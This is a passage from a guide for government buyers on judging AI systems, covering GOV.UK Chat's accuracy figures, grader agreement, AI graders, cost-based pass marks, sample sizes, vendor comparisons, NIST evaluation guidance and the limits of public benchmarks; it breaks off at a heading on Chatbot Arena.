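GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented public example of a team working out what "accurate" should mean. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, invited 1,000 people to try an early version in 2023. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) says the answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy demanded" for such a site, but doesn't define that level with a number.

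The team then wrote down six criteria, listed in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Answers had to stick to the GOV.UK pages the system had found, address the question, be accurate, be complete, be consistent from one time to the next, and avoid embarrassing the government. With each new version, the team aimed to improve at least one of these without making any other worse.

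Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the chatbot's answers to 1,338 questions that were within its scope. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers marked inaccurate dealt with only part of the question.

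In its accounts of the pilots, GDS gives no percentage that the chatbot had to reach before launch. It described 90% as in line with industry benchmarks, said it felt confident enough to widen access, and officially launched the chatbot in May 2026. By then, after seven weeks of quiet release, the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 questions and performed at the same level as in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

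The chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of all questions within its scope got a fully accurate answer. Accuracy can also vary by subject, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found it was below 90% on tax questions, though in a much smaller sample.

### Choosing graders and checking that they agree

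Caseworkers are the obvious graders for correctness and omissions, while claimants are better judges of whether a letter is clear and polite. Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a system wrote the letter, and at least two graders should grade the same batch separately.

The simplest check on two graders is to count how often they agree, but two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this.

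| | Second caseworker passes | Second caseworker fails |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker passes | 80 | 10 |
| First caseworker fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 replies. The first caseworker passes 90% and the second 85%, so if they graded at random at those rates, both would pass a reply 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. Agreement by chance is therefore 78%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

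κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.32 is poor. It is low because, as the table shows, both caseworkers failed only 5 of the 20 replies that at least one of them failed. If each had passed half of the replies, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa tends to be low when almost everything passes, so the agency should look at the counts as well.

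### When experts disagree about what is good

The two caseworkers should then go through the 15 replies they disagreed on and work out why. One of them may have misread the letter, or the rules may be unclear. If the rules are unclear, the officials responsible for the policy have to decide the answer and add it to the scoring guide. The caseworkers can then test the revised guide on new letters, because they would remember the answers they had agreed on for the old ones.

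Other disagreements remain however long people discuss them. One competent caseworker may want a short reply that a worried claimant will read to the end, while another, equally competent, wants every right spelled out in case of an appeal, and neither is mistaken. A manager can choose one style, accept both, or ask for short replies to simple questions and full ones for disputed decisions. A majority vote is risky, because three generalists can outvote the one specialist who has noticed a legal problem.

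Doctors disagree in a similar way about medical notes. In the test by Brunner and colleagues, neurologists rated the scribes' notes at about 41 out of 50, while cardiologists rated them at 32. The groups were small and the difference could be due to chance, but the discussions afterwards suggest a reason. Neurologists learn a lot from conversation and liked being able to keep eye contact. Cardiologists rely on earlier scans and blood tests, which the scribes couldn't access. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study of a scribe from the company Suki, pairs of experts graded notes from 97 visits. They agreed closely on every criterion in general medicine, but only moderately on 6 of 11 in cardiology. A hospital that averaged ratings across all its departments might buy a scribe that suits some and is nearly useless to others.

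### Grading by another AI model

Between rounds of human grading, another AI model often scores the replies. It receives the letter, the reply, the reference answer and the scoring guide, and returns a score, usually with reasons. GDS used AI graders to compare versions of GOV.UK Chat during development and relied on structured human grading for the performance estimates it gave to colleagues.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes several biases in AI graders. When comparing two answers, they often favoured one because of its position. Some preferred longer answers even when the extra text was only repetition. They may also have favoured their own writing, but the evidence was inconclusive. Still, the best grader, GPT-4, agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

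Those models are long out of date, so the agency has to test the grader it will use. It can swap the order of two replies, or pad one with repetition, and see whether the verdict changes. Length is especially important to check because chatbots tend to write too much. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), an account of testing a chatbot for policy work, prints a reference answer next to a chatbot's reply and calls the reply typically verbose. A model may also favour its own writing, so the agency can use a grader from a different developer. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude, while the Government Digital Service (GDS) mentions Amazon's Nova models as graders in its testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*. GDS doesn't give a reason, but the choice makes this bias less likely.

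The main safeguard is to compare the AI grader's grades with people's. Denton recommended starting with a very small set of grades that the team trusts, measuring the AI grader against it, and expanding from there. Giving the grader examples with good explanations helped, because a written scale alone doesn't show where a 2 ends and a 3 begins. On one of Scale's biggest projects, this work took one engineer two or three months full time.

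Denton was content for such a grader to be wrong 5% of the time, as long as it showed whether the system was improving. That error rate is reasonable during development, but it could make the grader useless for deciding whether to accept the system. If 95% of replies are good, a grader that passes every reply is wrong only 5% of the time and never catches a bad one. Its kappa against the caseworkers would be 0. The agency should therefore take the replies that caseworkers failed, measure how many of them the AI grader also fails, and repeat the check whenever the grading model changes.

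### Better than what?

Suppose caseworkers find that 92% of the system's replies are entirely right. The agency could compare that with perfection, with the average caseworker or with the service that claimants get now. Statistics can't settle which comparison to use, because each gives priority to different people's interests. Senior officials should make the choice openly, and before they see the results.

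An agency might require perfect answers because claimants are legally owed the right answer and often can't tell when they've been given a wrong one. The Government Digital Service applied a similar standard when it graded GOV.UK Chat against published guidance. Official answers also carry unusual authority, and the service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. But caseworkers make mistakes too, and an agency that rejects every imperfect system may be keeping a worse service.

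Comparing the system with an average worker seems fair because both are held to the same standard for the same job. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration made this comparison by giving recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The visits were partly designed to be hard. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

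An average also leaves out a difference in how people and AI systems fail. Fifty caseworkers make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. A system that misunderstands one rule may give the same wrong answer to everyone the rule affects, so its errors can be more concentrated on one group even if its error rate is the same as the caseworkers'.

The third option is to compare the system with the present process, including its delays, lost letters and tired staff, which is what claimants will continue to get if the agency buys nothing. An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 AI notes with the notes that clinicians had produced for the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher, with 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6. They were slightly less accurate but more thorough and better organised. The Veterans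 study found the opposite result, and the choice of comparison probably explains part of the difference, because a clinician working from a recording for a study has no next patient waiting. It can't explain all of it, because the trial was tiny and the two studies were set up differently.

This comparison sets a low bar when the existing service is bad. If the agency now takes six weeks to reply and gets a quarter of its letters wrong, even a poor system will look like progress. It can also be hard to identify the present process. The official record for GOV.UK Chat states that it had no comparable predecessor, yet names search and browsing as the alternatives. The record reports that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing alone and about level with search. GDS also reported that the chatbot scored higher than popular consumer AI assistants on questions about government, which is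 relevant because many people would otherwise use one of those assistants.

The agency can set a different standard for each aspect of performance. It could demand near-perfection in spotting letters about homelessness or self-harm, require answers to be as correct as a good caseworker's, and ask only that replies be faster and clearer than they are now.

### How people will work with the system

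Criteria for the system's output don't cover what staff and claimants do with it. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public buyers often leave this to suppliers. They propose writing requirements in five areas: explanations of the output, human control, users' skills and workload, record-keeping, and changes in the system's behaviour over time. One sample clause would require the system to let staff override any AI recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues based the proposal on a review of earlier research and haven't tried it in a real purchase.

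Ontario's experience shows why such clauses matter. Falk's defence of the scribes depended on doctors reviewing the notes, as official guidelines instructed, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended a compulsory confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to ask vendors whether this was feasible. A confirmation box is weak protection, though, because busy people learn to tick it without reading the notes.

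During a trial, the benefits agency can test how well caseworkers review letters by slipping drafts with known errors into their normal queue and counting how many they catch. If 8% of drafts contain a serious error and caseworkers catch three-quarters of those drafts, 2% of the letters sent will be wrong. If they catch only a quarter, 6% will be wrong. The agency might reduce the share of wrong letters by requiring the system to show the relevant rule beside each statement, or by giving caseworkers more time per letter.

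The buyer should also specify how many replies experts will check after launch. The UK Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Spot checks had also found higher error rates than the pilot did.

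Claimants need the same attention as staff. GDS tells new users of GOV.UK Chat that the chatbot can be wrong and puts links to the original guidance with its answers. But in the winter heating example, the chatbot opened with "No" before suggesting that the user check the income limit and linking to the right page. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group pointed out that someone could easily stop reading after the "No". The benefits agency could require the first sentence of every reply to be true on its own, and have graders check it separately.

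## Setting a pass mark and showing that it is met

The benefits agency now knows what to measure, but it still has to set a number for each criterion. The right numbers depend on the decision it is making, which here is whether the system can send replies on its own or a caseworker must keep checking every draft.

### Working out the pass mark from costs

Checking a draft costs the agency $4 of a caseworker's time. Suppose a wrong letter costs $200 on average, counting staff time to put it right, benefits paid in error and the claimant's own losses. If a share *p* of the drafts are wrong, sending them unchecked costs *p* × $200 per letter. Skipping the check saves money only if that is less than the cost of checking:

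*p* × $200 < $4, so *p* < 2%

The pass mark is therefore an error rate below 2%. At 1%, mistakes cost $2 a letter, half the cost of checking. At 5%, they cost $10 a letter, so paying caseworkers to check the letters is well worth it.

This calculation assumes that caseworkers catch every mistake. If they catch only three-quarters, a check prevents $150 of harm per wrong draft instead of $200, and the limit rises to $4 ÷ $150, or 2.7%. The $200 is also a rough estimate. If caseworkers did catch every mistake, the limit would be 1% at $400 and 4% at $100. An agency that counts only its own expenses, and leaves out a claimant's missed rent, will set the limit too high.

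One limit for all letters can also waste money. Suppose 80% of the letters are simple and the system gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 20% are complicated and it gets 8% wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, so checking everything and checking nothing both cost about $4 a letter. If caseworkers check only the complicated letters, and catch all the mistakes in them, the cost falls to $1.60.

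For the most serious mistakes, the same formula can give a limit too low to test in practice. If failing to notice that someone is about to lose their home costs $10,000, the limit is 0.04%, or one letter in 2,500. To show that the system met this limit, the agency would need to test it on about 7,500 such letters without a mistake. The agency would do better to have caseworkers read every letter that might be about homelessness.

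### How many letters it takes

A system that gets 2% of letters wrong can still do well on a short test by luck. The agency therefore needs a test that such a system would rarely pass, by convention at most 5% of the time. This is called 95% confidence. The chance that a system that passes is good also depends on how many bad systems vendors offer, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The easiest case is a test with no errors at all. A system with a 2% error rate gets one letter right with probability 0.98, and *n* letters in a row with probability 0.98^*n*. The agency needs the smallest *n* for which this is at most 0.05:

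*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

So 149 letters without an error are enough. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer, 150, and is easier to remember.

Suppose the system makes six errors in 500 letters, a measured error rate of 1.2%. This doesn't rule out a true rate of 2%, because a system with that rate would make six or fewer errors in 500 letters about 13% of the time. To find which rates the result does rule out, the agency raises the assumed error rate until six or fewer errors would happen only 5% of the time. That rate, called the upper confidence bound, is about 2.4%. With twelve errors in 1,000 letters, the measured rate is still 1.2%, but the upper bound is just under 2%, so the system passes.

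A good system is also more likely to fail a small test. The table shows the most errors the agency can allow and still be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and how often a system with a true error rate of 1% would pass.

| Letters tested | Most errors allowed | Chance that a system with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

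If the agency tested on 149 letters, it would usually reject a system that makes mistakes at half the permitted rate. Testing on 1,000 letters instead of 500 would cost about $5,000 more if a caseworker spent 15 minutes on each reference answer. A system with a 1% error rate saves $2 for every letter that goes out unchecked, so identifying such a system would save an agency that sends 50,000 letters a year about $100,000 annually.

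The agency may not have to pay separately for all those answers. While caseworkers are still checking every draft, it can use their corrections as test results, although a second person should carefully grade a sample to see what the caseworkers miss. The agency has to decide in advance how many letters to count. If it looked at the figures every Friday and stopped checking after the first good result, a bad system would have many chances to pass by luck.

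All of this assumes that the test letters are drawn at random from the same kind of post that the system will handle, so only the 300 letters the agency drew at random count towards the error rate, not the 100 difficult ones. With 300 letters, the agency can allow just one error. The letters also have to be reasonably independent. If half of them came in during one week and asked about the same rule change, a single misunderstanding could produce dozens of errors, and the sample would provide much less information than the same number of independent letters would. Graders can also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the wrong replies, the twelve errors they found in 1,000 letters were really about fifteen, and the system should have failed.

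### Telling two vendors apart

Suppose vendor A's system gets 93% of 400 letters right and vendor B's gets 92% of a different 400 right. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 400 + 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) = 1.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 2.6 points in B's favour to 4.6 points in A's. The agency has learned very little about which system is better. It would need about 5,300 letters per vendor to distinguish a one-point gap from chance.

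Testing both systems on the same letters helps, because neither vendor can then be lucky enough to get an easier set. The results might look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 12 |
| A wrong | 8 | 20 |

The scores are still 93% and 92%, but the 380 letters on which both systems were right or both were wrong don't help show which is better. Of the other 20, A got 12 right and B got 8. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the agency still can't choose between the vendors. But the confidence interval for the gap has shrunk from 3.6 points either side to 2.2, and about 1,900 shared letters would now be enough to distinguish a one-point gap from chance.

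Shared letters help most when rival systems fail on the same ones, and evidence suggests they often do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related questions. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the failed attempts.

If the vendors remain tied, the agency can reasonably choose the cheaper one, or read the 20 letters and see whose mistakes were worse. It shouldn't award purchasing points for each percentage point of accuracy, since a vendor could then win the contract by chance.

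### Average success and consistency

A system that succeeds 90% of the time on each independent try will succeed five times in a row 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. But tries are often not independent. If a system always gets the same 90% of letters right and always fails on the other 10%, it will succeed five times in a row on 90% of the letters. A system with an average of 90% could therefore have a five-in-a-row success rate anywhere from 59% to 90%, and the agency has to run each letter several times to find out what the rate is.

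The average is the right figure for the cost calculation because the system answers each letter once. Consistency matters when a task has several steps that all have to work, or when many people ask the same question and should get the same answer. It also affects what the agency can do about mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a buyer can work around failures that always fall on the same identifiable tasks, but not around failures that move from run to run. If the system always failed on the same identifiable kind of letter, the agency could send those letters to a caseworker.

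*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, measures consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The four questions in a group test the same skill with different names, wording or images. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model and estimated from the results how often four tries would all succeed. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on that question. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries leave out the failure, so its score for four correct tries is 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct tries on each of the four questions in a group, or 16 in total.

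| Model | One try | Four tries on one question | All 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models score 96–98% on one try and average 86% on the strictest measure. Most of the drop appears when the model also has to handle the three related questions, while repeating the same question lowers the score much less. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 61% of the time. The actual average is 86%, so the failures must be concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run.

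The top four models' one-try scores are also nearly tied. They have margins of about 1.5 points either way, so a buyer couldn't confidently rank the four on them. The strictest measure spreads the models out more, but its margins for the same four are wider, at 4 to 6 points.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had answered wrongly, so the benchmark is harder for AI than everyday work and doesn't show how often these models would fail in an office. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked the human participants to repeat a question. Those who tried one question from each group were right 91% of the time, below the leading models' score on one try. For the benefits agency, the breakdown by type of question is probably more useful. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a reason to test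 scanned and handwritten letters separately from typed ones.

### What NIST recommends

NIST has written two documents on these problems, both voluntary. The first, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), is the draft guidance of January 2026. It is about tests that a program can run and score, and is mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that use AI. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

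The draft says testers should balance four aims: comparing models fairly, keeping tests relevant to real use, keeping costs reasonable, and getting good performance out of each model. These aims can conflict, as they did when ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which harness to use. The draft also says testers should report how uncertain their results are and qualify their claims. It names two sources of uncertainty: variation in a model's answers to the same question, and the choice of questions.

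The Princeton University researchers wanted the draft to go further on consistency. It treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while they would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved, so a newer model could score higher without being more consistent. They also suggested that reports state whether a result supports use with or without a person checking the work, because 90% accuracy might be enough with a checker but inadequate without one. The agency's cost calculation leads to the same distinction.

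AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, but NIST's AI testing centre had not listed a final version in its news by early December. Other testers are using it anyway. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science referred people who test AI agents to it for advice on matters such as reliability.

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, was published in final form in February 2026, and the December list showed no newer edition. It distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions. NIST found that some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer such as the agency nearly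 always needs to know generalised accuracy, because the letters it receives in future will not be the ones in its test.

The distinction also affects how the agency should spend its testing budget. Running 200 letters five times each gives a precise score for those letters, but it does not replace testing 1,000 different letters. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from varying answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of letters.

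AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more ambitious method, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance *p* of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The method assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, and a program estimates everything together from the results of many models. NIST tried this with 22 models on three benchmarks and got narrower confidence intervals than with simple averages. The method can also distinguish questions that a model reliably gets wrong from those where its answer varies. On two sets of reasoning problems, the models averaged about 83%, but their answers to the same question varied less for problems about small tables than for those about logical fallacies.

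The more elaborate model requires extra assumptions, which may be wrong. A random sample and the simple calculation are enough for an agency that wants to know whether one system's error rate is below 2%. The elaborate model is worth the trouble for a central purchasing body that compares many systems on the same questions.

### Testing again after an update

A pass applies to the system that was tested, and vendors can change that system without the buyer doing anything. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from the highest level to low, its score on the strictest measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A vendor that lowered this setting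 to save money could make a system much less reliable and still truthfully tell the buyer that the model had not changed.

The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change to the model, its settings or its instructions, and to keep the old version available until the agency has tested the new one. The agency can then run both versions on the same letters, as it did with the two vendors. Suppose the new version corrects ten old mistakes in 1,000 letters and makes ten new ones. Its accuracy is unchanged, but staff who had learned where the old version went wrong will look in the wrong places. The agency also needs some new letters, because the vendor may have tuned the system to the old set. Until the new version passes, caseworkers should go back to checking its drafts.

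Some changes will happen without notice, so the agency should keep checking a random sample of letters after it stops checking every one. If it checks 50 a week, it will have checked 200 after four weeks. If the true error rate is still 1%, a sample of 200 will contain five or more errors about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 4%, it will do so about 90% of the time, so five errors are a sensible trigger for a full test. The strength of this check depends on the number of letters sampled and hardly at all on their share of the post, so a large agency doesn't need a much bigger sample than a small one to measure its overall error rate.

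Buyers shouldn't expect a settled method for this yet. In NIST's report AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe growing demand for monitoring AI after deployment, but say that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are only starting to emerge.

### Paying for results

The agency could also make some of the vendor's payment depend on the results. Paying the $0.50 fee only for correct replies would be simplest, but it would give the vendor little reason to improve. At a 2% error rate, the vendor would lose an average of one cent per letter, while the agency and its claimants would lose $4. If the vendor instead had to pay the full $200 for every wrong letter, even a 1% error rate would cost it an average of $2 per letter, four times its fee. It would raise its price or decline the contract. A deduction between $0.50 and $200 per wrong letter, with a cap on the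 total, seems more realistic.

If the whole payment depends on one test of 1,000 letters with twelve errors allowed, the thirteenth error would cost the vendor everything, so the vendor would have a strong reason to dispute the grading of each error. A system with a true error rate of 1% would also fail by bad luck about a fifth of the time, and vendors will charge for that risk. Reducing the payment gradually as errors increase would lessen both problems. The agency could also allow another attempt on new letters, but it should limit the number of attempts, because a system with an error rate of exactly 2% passes one such test about 4% of the time and at least one of three about 11% of the time.

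The contract also has to state whether the measured error rate or its upper confidence bound must be below 2%. On a 500-letter test, the upper-bound rule rejects a system that makes six errors, even though its true error rate is probably below 2%. The measured-rate rule accepts up to nine errors, so a system with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about one time in five. The upper-bound rule makes sense for deciding whether to stop checking letters, where a mistaken pass harms claimants. The measured rate is fairer for adjusting a monthly payment, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel out over a year.

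The payment formula also has to account for the letters that the system passes to caseworkers. A vendor paid only for correct replies can improve its record by referring every doubtful letter. If it refers 20% of letters, and each takes $10 of a caseworker's time to answer, the agency pays an average of $2 per letter received, on top of the vendor's fees.

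## What a score on a public benchmark tells a buyer

Before the benefits agency pays for tests on its own letters, it can look up how the models on offer scored on public benchmarks. Other people have already run these tests and published scores for most well-known models. How much the agency can learn from the scores depends on how closely the test matches the agency's work.

### The case for public benchmarks

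Public scores save a buyer a lot of grading. ARC Prize lists 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If a caseworker takes six minutes to grade a reply, at a cost of $4, grading 1,000 replies for each entry would cost $152,000. Using public scores to narrow the list to five would reduce that to $20,000. Public scores also save money on running the models. ARC Prize puts the cost of each of its GPT-6 Astra runs at between $17,000 and $50,000, and anyone can read the results for free.

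A public benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whereas a vendor's demonstration uses examples the vendor picked. Outsiders can also examine a public benchmark and report its faults, which they can't do with a vendor's private test.

Benchmarks are safer for ruling models out than for picking one. If a model scores far below its rivals on several tests that are close to the buyer's work, the buyer can probably drop it. It is much riskier to conclude that the model with the highest score will do the buyer's work well. That follows only if the tasks resemble the buyer's, the score comes from ability rather than memorized answers, the testers set the model up much as the buyer will, and the metric covers what the buyer cares about.

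### Whether the tasks resemble the work

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Nobody can directly measure AI abilities such as "reasoning" either.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks that go back to work by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. The first, convergent validity, is whether tests of the same ability give largely similar results. Models that do well on one set of maths problems should do well on another. The second, discriminant validity, is whether results differ more between tests of different abilities. If a maths benchmark and a letter-writing benchmark always rank models in the same order, both may be measuring something more general, such as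 how well models follow instructions. The agency can try a rough version of the first check by comparing how two customer-service benchmarks rank the same ten models. If the rankings are very different, at least one of the benchmarks is a poor guide to customer service.

Benchmark designers often leave out this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six AI conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks.

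| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used invented tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Scored by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

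Nearly half of the definitions covered ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. In addition, 12.3% of designers relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. The agency would have the same problem with a benchmark of tidy, typed letters that each ask one question.

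The percentages are approximate, because the experts often disagreed. For the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so they leave out newer benchmarks built from paid work. A benchmark can also be useful even if its designers gave no evidence that it was valid, but the buyer then has to judge its validity by reading some of the test items.

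### Benchmarks for government work

In January 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues asked the narrower question of what a benchmark for AI agents would have to contain to be useful to a government. Four of the five also worked on the review by Bean and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

They chose seven theories from research on public administration and automation. Each was well established, prominent in studies of government AI and distinct from the others. They then worked out what each theory implied for a test. For example, economists who study automation treat a job as a collection of tasks, while scholars of digital government study how tasks join up into processes. A benchmark should therefore include tasks that depend on each other. At the benefits agency, a system might sort a letter, find the claimant's record, apply a rule and write the reply, and a mistake in the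 first step would make the later steps wrong too.

The tasks should also be realistic, individually and as a set. Studies of failed systems, such as Michigan's MIDAS and the one behind the Dutch benefits scandal, often found that too much attention had gone to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. The tasks should come from the public sector or be subject to the same legal demands, since public bodies face unusually strict rules on fair process and documentation. Finally, the benchmark should report cost and fairness as well as success.

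The researchers used a keyword search of preprints and conference papers to find the 1,304 papers they analysed, although their methods section gives the number as 1,312. For each paper, an AI model wrote a short analysis and then answered yes, no or unknown on each criterion. To check the model's answers, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people on each, and revised their definitions three times. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. An alpha of 100% means perfect agreement, and 60% is the usual threshold for moderate reliability.

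| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and AI | People said yes | AI said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks form a process | 62.6% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 73.3% | 57.7% | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public sector | 73.2% | 79.3% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reports cost | 64.4% | 100.0% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Reports fairness | 47.8% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The last two columns describe only the hand-labelled papers, which the researchers picked so that every category would appear. In the full analysis, 20.7% of papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and 77.6% reported neither. No benchmark met all the criteria, and only eight had tasks that both formed a process and were specific to the public sector. Those eight covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so none would help much with benefits letters.

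Rystrøm and colleagues accept that the AI's labels were imperfect, but argue that it is unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark because people were generally stricter. People were stricter on process and realism, but the AI was stricter on public-sector relevance, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding still holds because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, and the AI agreed well with people on those two.

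A total of zero papers meeting all five conditions is also close to what chance would produce. If 20.7% of papers report cost and 1.9% report fairness, and the two are unrelated, only about 0.4% will report both, and the other three conditions reduce that share further. The separate shares are more useful to a buyer than the total.

A larger gap in the argument is that the criteria come from theory, and nobody has shown that benchmarks that meet more of them better predict results in government offices. Some criteria, such as cost and fairness, also matter less to a buyer because the agency can measure them on its own letters during a trial. But a trial can't make a benchmark about logistics relevant to benefits. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest using the criteria to judge how strong a signal a benchmark gives, and they accept that general tests, such as whether a model can follow a required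 format, are informative too.

### Contamination and saturation

To find out whether a high score comes from contamination, testers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software through its weaknesses. It scored 39% on a test rebuilt without historical weaknesses, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Old software weaknesses are widely described online, so the model's training data probably covered many of them. But the new tasks may also be harder, which could explain part of the 61-point drop.

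When a model scores higher on the public part of a benchmark than on the private part, it can be hard to tell why. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, both in the standard harness. The gap may exist because developers can study the public games, or because those games are easier.

The benefits agency can avoid contamination by testing on its own unpublished letters and, like NIST, keeping them from the developers.

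A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On ARC Prize's list, ten entries from June to November 2026 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, but range from 89.2% to 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A buyer who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would think all ten were equally good.

AI models now saturate benchmarks quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, ExploitBench and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where it scored 98%. noze points out that tables in the same announcement rank the model fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A vendor can usually find some benchmark on which its model scores near the maximum, so a buyer should ask for results on benchmarks the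 buyer has chosen.

A saturated benchmark is still useful. If every candidate scores about 98% on reading printed forms, and the forms resemble the agency's, the agency has little reason to pay extra for the model that scores 98.5%. It can choose on price and spend its testing budget on checking how well the models read handwritten letters.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

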